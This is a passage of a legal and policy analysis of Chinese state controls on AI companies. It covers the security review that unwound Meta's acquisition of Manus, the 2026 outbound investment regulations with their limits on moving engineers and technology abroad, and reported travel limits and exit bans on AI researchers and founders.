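If Alibaba alone keeps its largest models closed, its cloud business is enough to explain it. Official pressure would be a much more likely cause if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all stopped publishing their flagship weights within a few months of the catalogue taking effect, with no comparable change in their businesses.

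## Security review of foreign investment and the Manus decision

A foreign company can obtain Chinese technology by buying the business that owns it, and the export catalogue is poorly suited to stopping that. The state controls such purchases through foreign investment security review, which lets it block a deal, reverse it or attach conditions. On 27 April 2026 the office that runs the reviews prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore the year before. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) calls it the first acquisition that officials have publicly blocked under the current rules.

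### Three kinds of security review

Article 59 of the National Security Law of 2015 is the basis for several reviews, three of which matter most to AI companies. A foreign investment review covers foreigners who buy, build or gain influence over a business in China. A cybersecurity review can begin when an operator of critical infrastructure buys network products that may affect national security, or when an online platform handles data in a way that may affect it. It can also begin when a platform with personal data on more than a million users plans to list abroad. A data security review, under Article 24 of the Data Security Law, can cover anyone's data handling if it may affect national security.

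The internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021, just after Didi listed in New York, and later fined it more than 8 billion yuan. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* suggests that Didi's real offence was listing after officials had told it to wait. A 2023 review barred the American chipmaker Micron from selling chips for China's critical infrastructure. Neither case depended on a change of owner, so an AI developer could face a review over its data or equipment even if it sold no shares.

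### Which investments need a filing

The NDRC and MOFCOM issued the *Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment* in December 2020, and they took effect on 18 January 2021. China had already had rules for reviewing foreign takeovers since 2011. When the new measures appeared, Liu Wei, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that officials did not seem to have enforced the older rules strictly and had never published their detailed list of sectors.

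The measures require a filing for two groups of investments. The first is investment in defence industries, their suppliers, and anything near a military site, whatever the size of the foreign stake. The second is investment in important farm products, energy and resources, heavy equipment, infrastructure, transport, cultural products, information technology and internet services, financial services, key technologies and "other important fields", but only if the foreign investor gains actual control. The measures define none of these fields. They also set no minimum deal value, as Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules* (2020) points out, so investment in a start-up with ten employees can be covered. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), practitioners now accept that the list includes AI.

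An investor counts as having control if it holds at least half of the equity, if its votes can significantly influence board or shareholder decisions, or if any other arrangement lets it significantly influence the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology. A foreign fund with 15% of a model developer and a veto over its research budget could therefore have to file. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) warns minority investors not to assume they are safe, especially since they would have little say in how the company responded to a review.

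Either the foreign investor or the Chinese party must file before carrying out the investment, and they can consult the review office first. If they don't file, the office can order them to. The Chinese text limits this power to deals within the filing scope, although Pekingnology's translation extends it to deals outside the listed fields and O'Melveny describes it as covering any deal that nobody has filed. The difference may be small in practice, because "other important fields" could include almost anything. Government bodies, companies and members of the public can also suggest that the office review a deal, so a competitor could use a suggestion to try to obstruct one.

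### Stages, outcomes and reversal

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 15 working days | No review needed, or a general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, longer in special circumstances | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

The three stages add up to 105 working days, or about five months, and the parties may not complete the deal in the meantime. Time spent gathering extra material the office has asked for does not count, and the review period restarts if the parties change their plan. Morgan Lewis says the special review can be extended by at most 60 working days, but the measures set no maximum.

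The office can approve a deal with conditions if these would remove the effect on national security and the parties accept them in writing. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) gives keeping data in China and separating part of the operations as examples. It adds that companies often sound out officials while designing a deal, then change or drop it if the response is unfavorable. Published prohibitions would therefore understate the system's effect, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

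If the parties have completed a deal that the office prohibits, they must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and take any other steps needed to restore the situation that existed before the investment. The office can order the same if the parties refuse to file, obtain clearance with false information or persistently break the conditions. Such conduct also goes on their official credit records, which can lead other agencies to penalize them.

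The measures contain no fine for failing to file, so most foreign investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing, according to Withers. An investor who did not file risked, at worst, losing the deal, which could also happen after filing. This reasoning overlooked the cost of separating two companies after they had merged their staff and systems.

Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, so a company cannot challenge one through administrative review or a lawsuit. An exporter that fails to get a technology licence can try both.

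### Manus before the sale

The entrepreneur Xiao Hong founded his first company in Wuhan around 2015. In April 2022 he set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, where engineers built the early version of Manus, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in a legal analysis published by Chambers. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. The foreign structure therefore predated the product, which Xiao's team released by invitation in March 2025.

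Manus was an immediate success, and within weeks the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round and took a board seat. The press put the company's value at about $500 million. The US Treasury, which has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, asked questions about the investment. In the middle of the year, Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China. According to the law firm Withers, Manus also blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website, reportedly deleted its Chinese social media accounts, and very likely transferred its intellectual property to Singapore.

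According to Morgan Lewis, American investors often ask a Chinese start-up to close its Chinese entities, move its key people and stop serving Chinese customers. Each step makes the company look less Chinese to Washington, but Beijing may see them as a plan to take the technology out of the country.

By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. It announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the deal and that it would wind down Manus's remaining operations in China.

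MOFCOM announced on 8 January 2026 that it would work with other departments to assess the purchase under the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, cross-border data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. The Chambers analysis stresses that the ministry was listing subjects for the assessment and had not found a breach of any of these rules. In March Meta said the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a positive outcome, according to Quartz (2026). By then officials had called the two founders to Beijing and reportedly stopped them from leaving China.

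### The order and the unwinding

The decision of 27 April is one sentence long. In Geopolitechs' translation, the review office decided to "block the foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and required the parties to unwind the deal. The office gave no reasons, cited no article of law and named neither Meta nor the seller. O'Melveny identifies the legal basis from the name of the office that issued the decision, and says this was the first time officials had used the measures to undo a completed deal.

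The order came less than three weeks before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada thinks Beijing was testing how Washington would react. That is possible, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because the order came less than 16 weeks after MOFCOM announced its inquiry, well within the five months a full review can take.

According to BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*, some observers thought the order was largely symbolic because Meta had already received the technology and paid for it. However, Meta did not challenge the order, and the separation went ahead in stages. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product. Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company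 back.

On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It would delete the data that certain users had generated since it joined Meta on 29 December, according to *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that those users had until 23 August to back up their work. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in jurisdictions it did not name, so the deletion may have had as much to do with privacy law elsewhere as with the Chinese order. In early September TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was operating under its original founders.

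Most recently, Manus's parent company announced a funding round of more than $500 million on 8 October. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Manus has reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, a possible step towards a Hong Kong listing, but a person familiar with its plans said it would not begin that process before 2027.

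The order has therefore returned control of Manus to its founders, but it has not put the company back where it was in December 2025. Benchmark led the last funding round before the sale, whereas investors with strong Chinese connections led the one after it. If the joint venture goes ahead, the company will have closer legal ties to China than when Meta bought it. Meta and Manus also operated together for months, with Manus staff working in Meta's Singapore office. Even if Meta returns the shares and deletes the files, its engineers will still know what they learned about how Manus designed its agents. The terms on which Meta gave up the company are not public.

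### How the sale could be an investment in China

Meta is an American company, and the business it bought was registered and based in Singapore. The review measures apply to foreign investment "within" China, including indirect investment, and specifically mention acquiring the shares or assets of an enterprise in China. The office therefore needed some connection between the sale in Singapore and a business on the mainland, but it did not identify one in its one-sentence statement.

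Many lawyers have focused on the decision's use of the word "project". O'Melveny thinks the office chose the word to show that it was considering the underlying Chinese business rather than corporate formalities. The Chambers analysis argues that the word let officials treat the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter, though it concedes that the decision never specifies what the project included.

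The word "project" may not support that much. Xinhua's English report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), uses the phrase "the Manus acquisition project", where the project is the deal rather than what Meta bought. Officials also use the usual Chinese term for a project, 项目, to mean a case they are handling. When the two ministries explained the measures in 2020, they used it for the investments that companies file for review. The office may simply have been referring to its case on Manus.

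The companies that Manus left behind in Beijing offer a firmer connection. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) names two affiliates, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology and Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, and says both were still active. If the Singapore company or its parent controlled them, Meta acquired them indirectly when it bought the group. Morgan Lewis states that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese entity. Meta's promise to wind down the remaining Chinese operations suggests that some still existed in December, although they may have been very small.

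Control of the affiliates is also uncertain. Xiao personally held 28% of Beijing Butterfly Effect in early 2025. If he and other individuals owned it directly, buying the Singapore company would not automatically have included it. Chinese start-ups with foreign investors often use contracts to give the offshore group control in such cases, but no such contract for Manus is public.

The staff, code and data would connect the purchase to China only if they were still there when Meta bought the company. The engineers were mostly in Singapore by then, and people are not an enterprise's shares or assets. Code or patents that still belonged to a Beijing company would count as assets in China. If that company had already transferred them to Singapore, the transfer might have broken other rules, but Meta would have bought foreign assets. Zhou, a partner at the Beijing firm JunHe, says Manus reportedly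 depended on large amounts of data connected to China, but American lawyers had argued during the Benchmark investment that the company stored its data outside China.

Lawyers' explanations of the decision fall into roughly three groups, which have very different consequences for other companies.

| Reading | What connects the deal to China | Who could still sell to a foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|
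| Onshore companies | The affiliates that remained in Beijing | A company that has closed or sold all its Chinese businesses |
| Continuous transaction | The move abroad and the sale, taken together | Perhaps a company that moved long before anyone planned a sale |
| Origin of the technology | Where engineers developed the product and gained their expertise | Hardly any company that built its product in China |

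Morgan Lewis has the broadest reading, which it calls "origin over domicile". It says the NDRC looked at where Manus developed its technology, where the team learned its skills and how the intellectual property left the Chinese company. None of this appears in the decision, so the firm is inferring the reasoning from the result. Chambers presents its theory of a continuous transaction as a plausible reconstruction. Zhou expects regulators to put substance over form, and asks whether technology, people, data or operations remain materially connected to China.

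The reading based on onshore companies fits the measures best because it gives the words "within China" a meaning. If origin alone were enough, a business whose product was designed in Beijing would always count as Chinese, even if its owners and staff left. But the onshore-company reading makes the order hard to explain. If officials had cared only about two nearly empty affiliates, they could have let the deal proceed on condition that Meta sold them. They wanted the whole of Manus back, which suggests that they were considering the move and the sale together. No Chinese court will choose between these readings, since nobody can sue over the decision.

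Other governments have also blocked or reversed sales between foreign companies. The Chambers analysis notes that the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, in 2001 because of the effect on the European market. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to undo its purchase of Musical.ly, three years after the deal. The local connection was easier to see in both cases than in the Manus decision, because the merging companies had large sales in Europe and Musical.ly had a business and millions of users in America. The parties also received reasons that they could contest in court.

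Singapore did not object to the Chinese order. Caixin Global's *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026) reports that the national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China had not violated local laws. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that he also said a company's home country decides whether it may relocate to Singapore. His remarks don't settle what Chinese law means, but founders can no longer expect the Singapore government to defend their move.

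The office also needed a practical way to enforce the order, because it had no obvious means of seizing shares in Singapore. Morgan Lewis explains that China's leverage over companies abroad depends on what they and their founders still have to lose in China. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that Chinese advertisers provide a significant part of the company's revenue and thinks this probably explains why Meta gave in. Manus's founders were in China when the order came. China would find it much harder to compel a foreign buyer that had no Chinese income and was acquiring a company whose founders and their families all lived outside China.

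### Why officials did not use export licensing

Geopolitechs says many policy watchers and lawyers expected China to use its export controls against the deal. MOFCOM had listed them among the rules it would check, and officials had relied on them in the TikTok dispute. But the catalogue then in force did not name AI agents or large language models. Morgan Lewis regards this as the practical reason China chose the security review, which requires only an effect on national security, not a match with a listed technology.

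Some accounts do link the decision to the catalogue. Withers reports commentary that counts its entry on personalised recommendation among three "red lines" behind the decision, and considers it likely that Manus's reasoning engine was restricted technology. TechNode writes that core AI algorithms are restricted and that the parties reportedly skipped the required export and data procedures. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the entry, which focuses on users' preferences. An agent that books a trip or reviews code may not need to learn those preferences.

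O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis both point out that export controls, unlike the security review, give officials no power to unwind a deal. Even if Manus's technology had clearly been restricted, officials could have punished the exporter, but Meta would still have owned the company. Any unlicensed export probably took place when Manus moved to Singapore in mid-2025, months before the sale.

Chinese officials also considered using merger control, according to reports cited by O'Melveny. China's market regulator can examine a deal below the normal filing thresholds if there is evidence that it harms competition. But officials would have needed to show that harm, which would have been difficult because Meta's apps are blocked in China. Merger reviews are also usually long, and officials would have had to publish a reasoned decision, which the security review did not require.

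MOFCOM still had a role after this choice, because it leads the review mechanism jointly with the NDRC. The registration duty that began in October also covers foreign takeovers, and would have been useful to the ministry in January. MOFCOM could now learn of a similar sale beforehand, if the technology was on the list and had not already left the country.

### What one sentence tells other companies

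The order gave no reasons, so Xiao's team can't tell whether the deal failed because of the American buyer, the full transfer of ownership, the hurried move to Singapore or the missing filing. The next company has to guard against all of these. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada argues that this ambiguity benefits Beijing, since cautious companies will ask for permission that the law may not require, giving officials control without a formal decision.

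The sentence also doesn't describe what happened before the decision. The measures let the parties consult the office, answer its questions, change their plan or offer conditions. The Chambers analysis infers that a prohibition usually follows a failed negotiation, which is a sensible guess given that officials prefer quiet adjustments. But the deal had already closed, and no public record shows whether officials offered Meta a way to keep part of the business.

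Chinese state media tried to limit the alarm. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad* calls the decision unusual in both timing and force. The TikTok settlement three months earlier gives some support to the title's claim, since ByteDance kept ownership of its algorithm and licensed it to an American joint venture. Morgan Lewis recommends exploring similar alternatives to a full sale, including technology licences, investments in less sensitive parts of a business, and joint ventures that keep the core intellectual property separate. A frontier developer could still need approval under the export catalogue to license its technology.

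Since the decision, a buyer that once saw little to gain from filing with the office risks having to give back a company it has already paid for and absorbed. O'Melveny suggests that parties consider contacting the NDRC before they buy important technology of Chinese origin. The Chambers analysis advises them to make approval a condition of closing and to settle in the contract who bears the loss if approval is not granted. Buyers also have more reason to investigate where a start-up wrote its code, even if all its offices are now abroad.

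The case is probably a stronger warning to frontier developers than Manus's own technology would suggest. According to Geopolitechs, when the product appeared, people in the industry disagreed about how much of it was original and how much depended on other companies' models. Officials nevertheless reversed a $2 billion sale to keep the business from coming under American ownership. They seem very unlikely to allow Meta to buy DeepSeek or Moonshot, which train their own powerful models and still have their main operations in China.

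The decision may also make it harder for Chinese start-ups to raise money in the United States after they leave China. Before April, an American fund could argue that the Treasury's restrictions no longer covered a company that had cut its formal ties with China. Morgan Lewis points out that Beijing has shown it still has power over such a company, which gives Washington a reason to keep treating it as Chinese.

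## Rules on moving an AI company or its engineers abroad

Before its sale to Meta, Manus had moved to Singapore, a familiar route for Chinese start-ups that want foreign money. The Nation Thailand calls this "Singapore-washing". On 1 June 2026, five weeks after the Manus order, the State Council published Regulations on Outbound Investment that can apply to every part of such a move. They took effect on 1 July, and revised NDRC measures with more detailed procedures followed on 1 December.

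### Why start-ups move and what they take with them

A Singapore parent can make it easier to raise American money, because the US Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. It may also make it easier to buy chips. Since 2023, American export controls have taken account of where a buyer's ultimate parent is based, so a Chinese company gains little from opening a Singapore subsidiary but might gain from putting a Singapore company at the top of the group. Some foreign customers are also wary of sending data to a Chinese provider. Ellen Cheng, an entrepreneur who interviews Chinese AI founders for a podcast, told Lim and Loo for *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (2026) that many founders want to sell to the world and that Singapore is the best place to do it.

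Moving an AI company under a foreign parent transfers very little abroad by itself. The founders typically exchange their shares in the Chinese company for shares in a foreign holding company, which then owns the Chinese business or controls it by contract. The code, weights and staff can all stay in China. Copying the training code gives the foreign company the training method, and copying the weights gives it the finished model. Engineers who move abroad bring unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed and why. Technology can also be transferred through remote access, if staff in Singapore can log in to the servers in China and read the code there, even if no one copies files or moves abroad.

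### What counts as outbound investment

Chinese ministries have regulated outbound investment for decades, but these are the State Council's first regulations on it. Article 2 defines outbound investment as acquiring ownership, control, management rights or related interests in foreign companies or assets. An investor can do this directly or indirectly, by contributing assets or shares, providing finance or giving guarantees. Contributing code or patents to a Singapore company in return for its shares would therefore count, even if no money left China. Under Article 33, official rules also cover reinvestment abroad, as when the Singapore company sets up an American subsidiary. The regulations apply by analogy to investments in Hong Kong, so a company can't easily avoid them by using a Hong Kong parent.

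Investors include companies, other organisations and individuals resident in China. The last group matters most to start-ups, because their founders often own the foreign parent company personally. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* calls the inclusion of individuals perhaps the most significant feature of the regulations.

Article 12 refers investors to the existing procedures, and the regulations don't say which investments need approval. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* divides these procedures into three. The NDRC reviews the project, MOFCOM reviews the investor and its foreign business, and the foreign exchange administration reviews the money. Commercial banks have handled most of the foreign exchange registration since 2015, so a bank that doubts the paperwork can hold up a move even if no ministry has objected.

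The NDRC's revised measures require its approval for projects in sensitive countries or sectors. Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) gives conflict zones, weapons development and cross-border water resources as examples, and doesn't mention AI. Other direct investments need only a filing. Local companies file with the NDRC if they are investing $300 million or more, and with provincial officials if they are investing less. Almost any start-up's move would be below that threshold.

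The measures also name resident individuals as investors, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). This settles part of a question that the State Council had left to the ministries. The law firm Pillsbury had listed the other parts in its comments on the regulations: whether founders must report offshore companies they already own, and whether small holdings would be exempt.

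Investors must now also tell officials about some kinds of foreign pressure. 丁 and 张 (2026) report in *新版《对外投资管理办法》今天发布 12月1日起施行* that the measures improve the system for reporting serious adverse events and add an annual report. Both cover cases in which a foreign country demands technology or data, or requires a Chinese investor to dispose of shares. This would give Beijing a formal way to learn early of a dispute like the one over TikTok.

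### Penalties and the new security review

An investor that fails to file, or files false information, must correct the violation, forfeit any illegal gains and pay a fine of 0.1% to 0.5% of the investment. If it still does not comply, officials can raise the fine to between 0.5% and 1%, fine the managers responsible 20,000 to 50,000 yuan each, and order the investor to sell its shares and assets. They can also refuse its applications for up to three years or ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. Ministries could not impose penalties this heavy under their own rules, which according to Geopolitechs is one reason the State Council acted.

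The fines are small for a start-up because its foreign parent usually begins with little capital. On an investment of $2 million, the first fine would be between $2,000 and $10,000. An order to sell the shares would be far more serious because it could break up the group after foreign investors had bought in.

Article 15 creates a separate security review for outbound investments that affect or may affect national security. It also covers any later transfer or disposal of the assets involved. In the Manus case, the NDRC had to treat a sale in Singapore as an investment in China, and lawyers still disagree about how it did so. Under Article 15, officials could review such a sale as the disposal of an asset that a Chinese investor had acquired abroad, without having to identify a business still in Beijing. They would still need to show that an investor resident in China had made the original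 investment.

HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that officials had yet to define what triggers this review. Morrison Foerster warned in June that officials might also review moves already completed, much as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States began to examine closed deals after Congress strengthened it in 2018. The text neither authorises nor rules out reviews of completed moves.

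The State Council put the subject of the regulations on its legislative plan for 2025, and the drafting took more than a year. The Manus case therefore cannot have been their origin, although some observers thought it had prompted them. It may still have influenced the final wording on disposals, but Geopolitechs found no mention of any specific case in the regulations or the official explanation.

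### Sending, guiding and training engineers

Article 13 bars investors from using people to get around export controls. While investing abroad, they may not transfer prohibited technology to another country by any of these means:

- sending technical staff there;
- organising people to work there;
- giving technical guidance across the border;
- arranging cross-border training.

For restricted technology, the same methods are lawful only with permission. The list begins with "means such as", so it is not complete. A weekly video call in which a Hangzhou team helps Singapore colleagues fix a failing training run looks like cross-border guidance, and a three-month visit to learn how the system works looks like training.

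The article controls the technology that people carry rather than the people themselves. The Nation Thailand describes it as barring companies in sensitive industries from moving technical staff without approval, but the text neither lists industries nor creates a permit for staff transfers. A company may send an engineer to Singapore to sell software or work on unrestricted technology, although other officials may use separate rules to stop the engineer from travelling.

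Its reach therefore depends on the export catalogue. The AI entries now in force barely cover general language models, so most engineers who train them would take nothing restricted abroad. If the October draft became final, engineers who knew the core technology of a restricted model could need a licence before passing it on in Singapore, even if they took no documents.

Lawyers differ slightly on how much of this is new. Morrison Foerster says the older rules focused on formal transfers such as licences, technical services and source code, and did not expressly cover relocating engineers or giving foreign staff access to a development environment. But the export rules already applied to technical services and to transfers "by other means", so officials could have argued before that they covered both activities. Article 13 makes it much harder for a company to claim that it did not know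 they were covered.

Morgan Lewis (2026) reads the article more broadly, as covering a licensing deal that sends engineers abroad even if the Chinese company buys no shares. This reading is hard to reconcile with the article's opening words, which limit it to investors conducting outbound investment. The practical difference may be small, since the ordinary export rules would require a licence for the same deal if the technology is restricted.

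Article 13 also has no fine of its own. The penalty articles cover prohibited investments, missing filings, defiance of the security review and unfair business conduct. If an investor breaks another law while investing abroad, the authority responsible for that law handles the violation, so an unlicensed transfer through staff would probably lead to the ordinary export penalties.

An engineer who resigns and finds a job in Singapore without a company organising the move is not obviously an investor. If the new employer pays partly in shares, however, the engineer acquires an interest in a foreign company, possibly while still resident in China. Treating every employee with stock options as an outbound investor would be a stretch, but nothing in Article 2 excludes them.

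### An invented move from Hangzhou to Singapore

Suppose two founders living in Hangzhou own a start-up whose coding model has 300 billion parameters and ranks outside the global top ten. They want a parent company in Singapore, with twelve engineers and a copy of the training code there.

| Step | What it might need | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The founders put $2 million into a new Singapore company | Foreign exchange registration through a bank; an outbound investment filing | Whether individuals file in the same way as companies |
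| The Singapore company buys the Hangzhou one | Foreign investment security review; if the October draft lists the technology, the interim registration with MOFCOM in force since 16 October 2026, which is not a licence | Whether a buyer owned by Chinese founders counts as foreign |
| Twelve engineers move | No approval under the outbound rules unless they transfer restricted or prohibited technology | When knowledge counts as a transfer |
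| The company copies its training code | Contract registration if the technology is free to export; a licence if it is restricted | Whether the code belongs to one particular model |
| An American company buys the group | Outbound security review, and possibly the review used for Manus | What triggers the outbound review |

The first step is probably the easiest. Judging by the published examples, AI is not a sensitive sector, so the founders would expect to file with provincial officials in Zhejiang rather than seek NDRC approval.

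The second step makes a foreign company the owner of the technology, although the founders still own the same business. If the October draft covered the model, the founders would arguably have to complete MOFCOM's interim registration, because that duty also applies when a technology's owner becomes a foreign company, even if no file has left Hangzhou. They would need a licence only once the revised catalogue was in force, and only to move the technology itself abroad.

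The third step is simple if the start-up works only on its coding model, which no entry now in force clearly covers. If three of the twelve engineers had also built a recommendation system for an earlier product, they could still move, but the company would need a licence before they rebuilt that system in Singapore or taught colleagues how it worked. Such teaching is hard to separate from general skill, because an engineer who has built one recommender will build the next one better. Morrison Foerster advises companies, before they restructure, to record who developed each technology, which company owns it and who can open the code repositories. Those records might be the only way to show later that an engineer took general skill and not a particular system.

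The October draft would restrict the core technology of models above certain limits, but it doesn't resolve how those limits apply to copied training code. The same code may be able to train a model of 300 billion parameters or one of 3 trillion. On a narrow reading, the start-up could export its code freely today, and the Singapore team could use it next year to build a model over the limit. That model would never have been in China, but if the engineers still in Hangzhou helped to train it, their guidance could require a licence. Each later update to the code could also require one if the start-up's own models in China had passed the limit by then.

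Copying the training data abroad would fall under separate rules. Geopolitechs notes that the Cyberspace Administration oversees data transfers, so the start-up could satisfy the NDRC and MOFCOM and still have to leave some of its data in Hangzhou.

### Early reactions from founders and investors

Investors and advisers disagree about how big a change this is. A former Chinese venture capital executive quoted in *How deep does China look?* (O'Mahony and Zhao, 2026) said the regulations end many of the grey areas technology companies relied on, and that steps once used to move technology into foreign structures may now be unlawful in themselves. Cheng told Lim and Loo that the AI founders she works with were largely unfazed, because they already knew they would still have to follow Chinese rules on talent and data after moving to Singapore.

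Both may be right about the people they know. An investor planning a sale to an American company has lost a lot, while a founder who mainly wants foreign customers can still open a Singapore office. Liu Tingting, a lawyer at Stephenson Harwood, expected deals to slow down because AI and robotics companies, unsure which approvals they needed, would seek more than were strictly required. Celia Yin, whose firm helps Chinese companies set up in South-East Asia, said clients were waiting to see how officials would apply the rules.

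These interviews took place within days of 1 July, so they mostly offer predictions. State media have since stressed that investment abroad continues, and Xinhua reports outbound direct investment of $128.62 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. That total doesn't show whether AI start-ups are still moving abroad, because it covers all industries and six of the nine months came before the regulations took effect.

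Manus is the best-documented case of officials undoing a company's move abroad. They used the foreign investment review because the new regulations did not yet exist. The order targeted the sale, however, and Manus has not reported moving its headquarters back to China.

### Starting abroad from the first day

If the risk lies in moving technology out of China, a founder can avoid it by developing the technology elsewhere. The law firm Freshfields expects officials to trace where a company developed its technology and how it moved abroad, rather than check only where the company is registered. That would strengthen the incentive to start abroad, because a start-up that moves after its product succeeds would have to explain its history in China, whereas one that developed its product in Singapore from the start would not. On this argument, the regulations help China keep its existing companies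 but encourage ambitious founders to leave before they have developed technology the state would want to control.

Setting up a foreign company early is not enough to protect founders from Chinese controls. Manus had one before it had a product, but its engineers built the first version in Beijing. To gain much protection, founders would have to hire and do their research abroad from the start, which means paying higher salaries and giving up easy access to China's many AI engineers. Many would also lose the support of Chinese local governments and investors when they most need money.

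Founders who start their company abroad may still fall under the regulations. If they live in China when they set it up, doing so is itself an outbound investment. Lawyers at Han Kun warn that the rules may also apply to Chinese citizens who have lived in Singapore for years, including permanent residents there, if they keep significant ties to China. The regulations cover residents rather than citizens, so a founder who has settled abroad has a good argument against this reading. That argument is weaker for a founder with a Chinese passport and a flat and family in Hangzhou, who would also lose much more if it failed.

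## Limits on foreign travel by AI engineers and founders

The outbound investment rules control what engineers may teach or build abroad, but not whether they may travel there. Since early 2025, several news organisations have reported limits on travel. Officials advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, DeepSeek's parent company reportedly collected some employees' passports, and government agencies later told selected people at private companies to seek approval before going abroad. Officials also stopped two founders of Manus from leaving China. Most of this happened before September 2026, when a State Council order first linked exit bans to breaches of the technology export rules.

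### Advice to avoid the United States

The Wall Street Journal published the earliest of these reports on 28 February 2025. Citing people familiar with the matter, it wrote that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Timsina (2025) summarised the story for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, reporting that officials gave this advice because they feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The second fear has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States.

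The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, though GZERO Media (2025) stressed that there was no official ban. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials wanted executives to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that anyone who went had to report in detail on their contacts after returning. None of these accounts mentions a penalty for ignoring the advice.

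The State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. All the retellings rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, but Bloomberg's own unnamed sources later partly supported the account. They said in May 2026 that some private-sector engineers had been required for some time to report foreign travel plans to the authorities, though not necessarily to get approval.

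### Passports at DeepSeek

The Information, an American technology news site, first reported travel limits on DeepSeek's staff on 14 March 2025. In *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, Osawa and Liu wrote, citing three people, that company executives had barred some employees who develop AI models from travelling abroad freely. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding their passports, according to Firstpost's account of the same story. The stated reason was that these employees might have access to trade secrets or state secrets.

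It is unclear who was behind the travel limits. Osawa and Liu attribute the order to company executives, whereas Firstpost describes it as part of a stricter, government-influenced regime. The Decoder reported that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state was responsible, or how many people were affected. The number was small, since DeepSeek then had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200. DeepSeek's model had just become world-famous, so the company had its own reasons to worry about rivals hiring its staff. But officials in Zhejiang had begun screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management, which makes some official involvement in the travel limits plausible.

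Later articles sometimes give the wrong year for the travel curbs at DeepSeek, which began in March 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, written after Bloomberg's report of May 2026, says DeepSeek's staff began handing in passports "in March", which a reader would take to mean March 2026. It also places this shortly after the release of R1 in January 2025. The wrong year makes the curbs look like a response to Meta's purchase of Manus, which came nine months after they began.

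A claim about December 2025 has even less support. The Cryptonomist's *China AI travel restrictions require approval for some Alibaba, DeepSeek leaders* (2026) says Bloomberg reported limits on some DeepSeek executives that month. Bloomberg's May 2026 article describes earlier travel limits but doesn't mention any such report. The Cryptonomist also places the exit bans on Manus's founders before December 2025, although they came three months after it. The December claim may be a garbled version of the March 2025 story, and without an original report it shouldn't count as a separate case.

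### The exit bans on Manus's founders

The best-documented exit bans in Chinese AI are those on Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao. The Financial Times reported them on 25 March 2026, while officials were reviewing the company's sale to Meta. The NDRC had called the two men to a meeting in Beijing that month, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. After the meeting, officials told them they could not leave China because of a regulatory review, but could travel within the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) adds that the Financial Times had three sources, and that officials had questioned the founders about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules.

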